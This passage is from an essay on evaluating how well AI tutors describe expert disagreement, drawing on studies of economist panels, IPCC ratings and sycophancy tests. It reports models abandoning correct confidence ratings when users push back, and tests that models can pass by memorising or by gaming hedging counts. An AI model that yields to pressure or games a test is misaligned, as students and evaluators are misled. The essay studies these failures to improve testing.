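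The study has a serious flaw as a test of calibration to expert disagreement, because it mostly scores models against the most common vote. Gürdal and Torul conclude that models fail on contested questions rather than on recent ones. The models' errors grew over the years, but the trend shrank by about 74% and was no longer distinguishable from chance once the researchers accounted for how divided and uncertain the panel's economists were. However, a randomly chosen panellist would also do worse on contested questions, matching the most common vote 95% of the time when the panel splits 95/4/1 and only 45% of the time when it splits 45/30/25. Part of the models' decline therefore comes from the way they were scored. Gürdal and Torul acknowledge that on divided questions their measure doesn't distinguish agreeing with the leading view from being right.

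The same flaw affects a result that favours the models. Thirteen of the 15 had a smaller calibration error than the economists, meaning their stated confidence was closer to how often they matched the most common vote. By this measure, an economist who is sure of a minority view is overconfident, even if she later turns out to be right.

Gürdal and Torul also asked each model to vote, whereas a tutor needs to describe how economists vote. A model could choose "agree" and still correctly report, if asked, that only 45% of the panel did.

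Comparing pairs of respondents avoids the problem with using the most common vote. On the one-third of statements that divided economists least, two economists gave the same answer 46.5% of the time, and two models did so 79.6% of the time. On the most divisive third, the figures were 31.2% and 61.0%. The models varied more when the economists did, but even on the most divisive statements, two models were almost twice as likely to agree as two economists. A tester therefore can't replace a panel of economists with a panel of chatbots from different companies.

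### Before and after the cutoff

If a model only reproduces published results from its training data, its errors should jump on polls newer than its training cutoff. Gürdal and Torul tested this on two older models, for which several years of later polls were available, using questions from a year and a half on either side of each cutoff. Gemini 1.5 Pro's average error rose by 0.213 points on the five-point scale (p = 0.028). Claude 3 Haiku's fell by 0.053, which could easily be chance (p = 0.664).

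The result for Gemini is consistent with memorisation. The researchers point out that Claude's result doesn't show that the model reasoned its way to the answers. At the panels' average rate, three years of polls contain fewer than 200 statements, so the comparison could miss a moderate jump in errors. Errors might also change at the cutoff because economists happened to vote on harder questions afterwards.

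### Confidence ratings in climate reports

Many statements in IPCC reports have a confidence rating in brackets, which testers can use as an answer key outside economics. Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2023), in *ClimateX*, collected 8,094 such statements and set aside 300 for testing. In June 2023 they hid the ratings and asked models to choose between low, medium, high and very high. GPT-4 was right at most 47% of the time. Three educated non-experts averaged 36.3%, and guessing would give 25%.

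The models rated low- and medium-confidence statements too highly on average. Some of this overrating is unavoidable, because a wrong answer about a "low" statement can only be too high. GPT-4's overall average was nearly correct, so it must have rated some of the higher-confidence statements too low. Its answers bunched in the middle, like those of the tutor that always reports 70/17/13.

Models were also about twice as good at telling the levels apart in the IPCC report published before GPT-3.5's training cutoff as in the two published after it. This suggests that they were remembering the earlier report, although the difference could also arise because the three reports cover different subjects.

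Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, repeated the test with newer models. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 48.7% without a search tool, hardly better than GPT-4 two years earlier, and 89.3% with one. Giving the related Gemini 2.5 Flash more room to reason made it more overconfident. The researchers conclude that models need information more than longer reasoning. But a search can turn up the original IPCC sentence with its rating attached, so the high score may mostly show that the model can look up a published answer. That skill is useful in a tutor, but it won't help with a question that no official body has rated.

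An IPCC rating, like other joint statements, can also hide dissent. Testers can use the ratings to check whether a tutor conveys the strength of the evidence, but not whether it accurately describes how experts are divided.

### Simulated panels

A developer might have a model imagine a panel of experts one by one and count their votes. Graham, Harvey and Jha (2026) tried something similar in *CFOs Meet LLMs*, using a quarterly survey of chief financial officers run by Duke University and two Federal Reserve banks. They gave GPT-5.4 a profile of each executive and asked it to predict how optimistic that person had been about the American economy, on a scale from 0 to 100. They then compared its predictions with 6,075 real answers from 2002 to 2025.

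The simulated panel disagreed too little. Within each quarter, the standard deviation of its answers averaged 0.75 of the real panel's. The ratio was only 0.26 for people answering the survey for the first time, but 0.90 for those whose earlier answers the researchers could supply. The model could apparently reproduce roughly what finance chiefs think in general, but it could predict how a particular person would differ only when given that person's earlier answers.

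The Clark Center publishes its panellists' past votes, so a developer simulating a panel of economists could give the model those votes. Historians and archaeologists have no such record, and a simulated panel of them might look much more united than the real profession. The 25% figure for finance chiefs doesn't apply to scholars, though, because a finance chief's optimism depends partly on temperament and on her company's performance.

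*Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) warns that improving individual predictions can make the overall split less accurate. For example, if 70% of a panel agree and 30% disagree, a model that predicts "agree" for everyone is right 70% of the time but shows no disagreement. A model that randomly assigns "agree" to 70% of the panel and "disagree" to 30% gets the split right, but predicts individuals correctly only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). A tutor's developer should prefer the model that gets the split right.

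### Why hedging is not calibration

Counting hedging words is much easier than polling experts. Madras and colleagues included such a test in their November 2026 study of how to find patterns in models' behaviour. An AI system asked GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, about contested topics, such as whether seed oils cause inflammation or what caused the collapse of Bronze Age societies. Software then counted the hedging words in each reply, and a reply passed if it contained at least one. The researchers assumed that a well-calibrated model would hedge on contested topics at least 67% of the time.

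Counting hedges was enough to check a statistical method on a behaviour that software can measure, but it would be a poor test of a tutor. "Seed oils may cause inflammation" and "seed oils may be harmless" both pass, but a student wouldn't learn from either one what most researchers think. A reply that gave the exact results of a survey could fail, because those results don't need hedging. On a settled question, hedging is an error. A tutor that says vaccines "probably" don't cause autism suggests a doubt that researchers don't have.

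Hedges are also unreliable signs of how sure a model is. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, studied phrases such as "I think" and "it is likely" in answers from 13 models to 11 sets of questions. They estimated a model's confidence in a sentence by repeating the question several times and counting how many new answers contradicted the sentence. Readers could learn what "it is likely" meant if a model used it only when about 70% of the new answers were consistent with the sentence.

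No model was that regular. For GPT-5, the confidence that went with a phrase in one part of a question set predicted its confidence in the rest of that set to within about 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. The average error rose to 0.26 on a different set. The phrases also had similar meanings, so a reader could learn little more from "I think" or "it is likely" than that the model had hedged. Most models seemed to rank the phrases consistently across sets, but for several of them this was largely because hedged sentences differed from unhedged ones. When Liu and Cohan left out unhedged sentences, the correlation between rankings fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

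Asking a tutor to state its confidence as a number doesn't solve the problem. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which models reported 94% confidence on average, regardless of the quality of their explanations.

A tester has to compare the tutor's account with the experts' votes, because the tutor's tone and confidence don't show how much the experts agree. Even a model that expressed its own confidence perfectly could misdescribe the experts. It might be completely sure that economists are divided, or unsure what a nearly unanimous profession thinks because its training data included little on the subject.

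### A test for tutors

A better test would start with statements experts have voted on and turn each one into a question a student might ask. The wording has to match closely, so if the experts voted on a $15 minimum wage, the student's question should mention $15. The set should include questions where experts agree, where they are divided, and where most are uncertain.

The tester would ask how economists divided on the minimum wage in 1990, 2000, 2011 and 2020–21, and compare the tutor's answers with the American Economic Association's surveys. A tutor that gave the 1990 split as the latest one would score 0.163, while one that gave the 2011 split would score only 0.02. A score of 0.02 is hard to distinguish from noise on a single question, but the error would be detectable across a hundred. Dated questions also reveal the reverse mistake of projecting today's opinion onto the past. This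 matters because Guan and colleagues found models much less accurate about old medical guidelines than current ones.

Instructions can help keep later events out of a model's answers. Graham and colleagues told their model to use only information from before each survey. With a cutoff of 14 February 2020, its predictions showed no drop in optimism ahead of the pandemic, even though it could search the web. This result covers only one quarter, so a tester should try other turning points. For example, a tutor describing what archaeologists thought about the first Americans as of 1990 should not report that most accept Monte Verde.

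The tutor should answer in its own words, because students don't ask it to choose from five options. A tester can convert the answer into a vote distribution by showing it to readers who don't know the subject and asking each of them how many of 20 economists would agree, be uncertain or disagree. Koehler asked a similar question of people who had read economists' comments. The readers' estimates measure what a student would take from "most economists" or "some researchers", so the tester doesn't have to decide in advance what those words mean.

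The tester should score each reader separately and then average the scores. Suppose half the readers of a vague answer think that all economists agree and half think that all disagree. Their average estimate is 50/0/50. If economists really are split 50/0/50, that average looks perfect, even though every reader is wrong and would score 0.5.

Gürdal and Torul used software to turn prose into a distribution of support across five possible answers. The software measured how similar each model's short reason was to a reference statement for each answer, then converted the similarities into percentages. By this method, "strongly agree" received 22.3% of the models' support on average, although the models had chosen it 0.1% of the time. The researchers think the reasons reveal convictions that don't show in the votes. But a sentence can resemble a strongly worded statement because it discusses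 the same facts, and its similarity to five statements doesn't show how many economists hold each view. Human readers are slower, but they can judge what a tutor's account says about how economists' views are divided.

After the free answer, the tester would ask the tutor directly to estimate the vote. If the estimate is accurate but the free answer misled readers, the fault is in how the tutor writes. If the estimate and the readers' impression are both wrong, the tutor probably needs better information. Zyskind found that models often judged a research question correctly and then described it misleadingly, which suggests that the writing problem may be common.

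### Students who push back

A tutor that describes expert opinion correctly may change its account when a student disputes it. Koneru and colleagues tested this with 770 claims from the US National Climate Assessment, whose authors give confidence ratings much like the IPCC's. They asked 19 small and medium-sized open models to choose the right rating. In some versions, the user insisted on a wrong rating, claiming to know the field, questioning the model's judgement or saying that several researchers disagreed.

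Mistral-7B chose the right rating 52.9% of the time when the user was neutral, but only 4.3% of the time when the user mentioned other researchers' opinions. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy dropped less in response to other researchers' opinions, but it fell from 31.8% to 14.7% when the user questioned the model's judgement. A tester therefore needs to try more than one kind of objection. The messages also ended by telling the model to rate the claim accordingly, so some of the change may come from following that instruction rather than from lower confidence in the original rating.

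A steady score alone doesn't show that a tutor judges claims well. Gemma-3-270M, a tiny model, scored 54.2% whether or not the user mentioned other researchers. But a model could score almost the same by answering "high" every time, because 53.9% of the claims had a "high" rating.

Extra evidence sometimes made models easier to sway. When the user cited other researchers, Gemma-3-12B was right 26.9% of the time with the claim alone, 16.6% with a summary of the evidence, and 11.7% with the summary and a list of gaps in the research. Its accuracy rose to 47.3% when it was also given the authors' explanation of their rating. A tutor that tells a student about gaps in the research should probably also be given the experts' overall judgement.

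A test for tutors would use three conversations. In the first, the student would object that all economists expect job losses, and in the second that none do. The tutor's account of how economists are divided should stay about the same in both. In the third, the student would cite a real survey that is newer than the tutor's information, and the account should change. The third conversation is needed because a tutor that ignored everything students said would get full marks on the first two.

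### Statements newer than the cutoff

The Clark Center's panels completed more than 500 polls in about 14 years, so testers can keep adding statements that no current model was trained on. Ideally, they would record a tutor's answer after the centre publishes a question's wording but before it publishes the votes, or write their own statements and commission a poll.

The tutor should answer these questions both with and without its search tool. Its answers without search show how well it estimates a division of opinion that nobody has yet reported. Once the votes are public, its answers with search show whether it can find and describe them. Students need a tutor with both skills, but a tutor could get a good combined score by finding polls while failing on every question that lacks one.

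The tester also needs a human comparison for new statements, since they may be harder than old ones. The tester could ask economists outside the panel to predict the panel's vote. If those economists also score badly, a poor score from the tutor is to be expected.

### Who belongs on the panel

A tutor's score depends on whose votes the tester counts. In *Silicon Experts*, 759 of the 885 statements were put to the American panel. All 15 models matched American panellists more often than European ones, with a gap of 3.2 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.6. A tester who used only the American panel would miss this difference.

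Even eminent experts sometimes vote on questions outside their specialism. When the Kent Clark Center asked European economists about the effects of generative AI, Jan Eeckhout of Pompeu Fabra University wrote that computer science and AI specialists were better placed to judge the technological challenges. Ten of the 50 panellists didn't answer. On the minimum wage, a tester could poll all economists or only those who have published on low-paid work. The specialists know the studies better but are more likely to share one school's assumptions.

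It is best to score the tutor against both groups and publish both results. If the groups differ a lot, a good answer mentions the difference, and a tutor that does so shouldn't lose marks for not matching either group's vote exactly.

The centre also publishes results weighted by each panellist's confidence. Gürdal and Torul found that the most confident economists were less likely than moderately confident ones to share the most common view, so this weighting can make a minority look larger than it is. Testers should therefore be wary of using the weighted results as the main answer key.

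### Subjects without a regular poll

Historians and archaeologists aren't regularly polled on their views, so testers have to create the answer key themselves. The most direct way is to invite everyone who has published on a subject in, say, the past ten years to judge a few statements, and to report how many replied. For Reconstruction, the statements would need to separate facts from questions of interpretation, such as when the period ended. Some historians would object to the wording of an interpretive statement rather than agree or disagree with it.

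Counting published positions is relatively easy but can exaggerate a dispute. An archaeologist who doubts the new date for Monte Verde has a reason to publish a reply, while one who finds the date unsurprising may never write about it. The HistoricalMisinfo dataset doesn't solve this problem, because it doesn't record how historians divide.

Where a poll is impossible, several specialists could independently estimate what share of their field accepts a claim. If their estimates run from 50% to 70%, the tester should treat any figure in that range as correct. This makes the test less precise, but it is better than scoring the tutor precisely against a guess.

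### Errors by AI graders

Thousands of answers are too many for people to read, so testers will want an AI model to estimate what a reader would conclude from them. That model's training data probably also covers the minimum wage debate. If a tutor writes only that "economists have studied this closely", the model may draw on what it learned in training about how economists disagree, and grade the answer as if the tutor had described that disagreement.

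The tester can give the grader the same answer with invented names, replacing "economists" with a made-up profession and the minimum wage with a made-up policy. If the grader's estimate of the vote changes, it was using its own knowledge. The tester can also write answers with a known split, such as "a third agree and the rest disagree", and check that the grader recovers those numbers.

Using several graders helps less than it seems to. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) warns that automatic judges may make correlated errors, and the high agreement between models in *Silicon Experts* supports this concern. If most of the graders share a mistake, a majority vote will repeat it. People should therefore read a random sample of the answers, including some on which all the graders agreed.

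A grader from the tutor's own developer may also favour the tutor's style. Gürdal and Torul had a related problem. They compared the reasons given by 15 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, with reference statements that Claude Sonnet 4.6 had written. They point out that this may have favoured the Claude family.

### Training to the test

Once a test matters to schools, developers will train their tutors to pass it. Such training can raise the score of even a model that would make a poor tutor. In the 2025 climate study, Lacombe and colleagues trained RoBERTa-Large, a small language model from 2019, on the statements outside their test set. It then chose the right confidence rating 53.7% of the time, more often than any of the far larger models did without search. It may have learned which topics and phrases tend to come with which rating.

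A hedging count is the easiest test to beat, since a developer only has to make the tutor write "may" more often. The squared distance is harder to game, because a tutor that hasn't seen the vote gets its best expected score by reporting its actual estimate. A tutor can still memorise published votes, so testers should keep some statements secret, replace them regularly and compare the tutor's scores on secret and published statements.

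Testers can also reverse a statement. If a tutor reports that 45% of economists think a $15 minimum wage would lower employment and 25% think it would not, it should report about 25% agreement and 45% disagreement when the student asks whether employment would hold up. A tutor that has only memorised the original poll may report 45% agreement both times.

Companies also update their models, sometimes without changing the product's name, so a tutor that described economists' views accurately in September may not do so in January. The tester should record the date and version, and repeat the test after each update.
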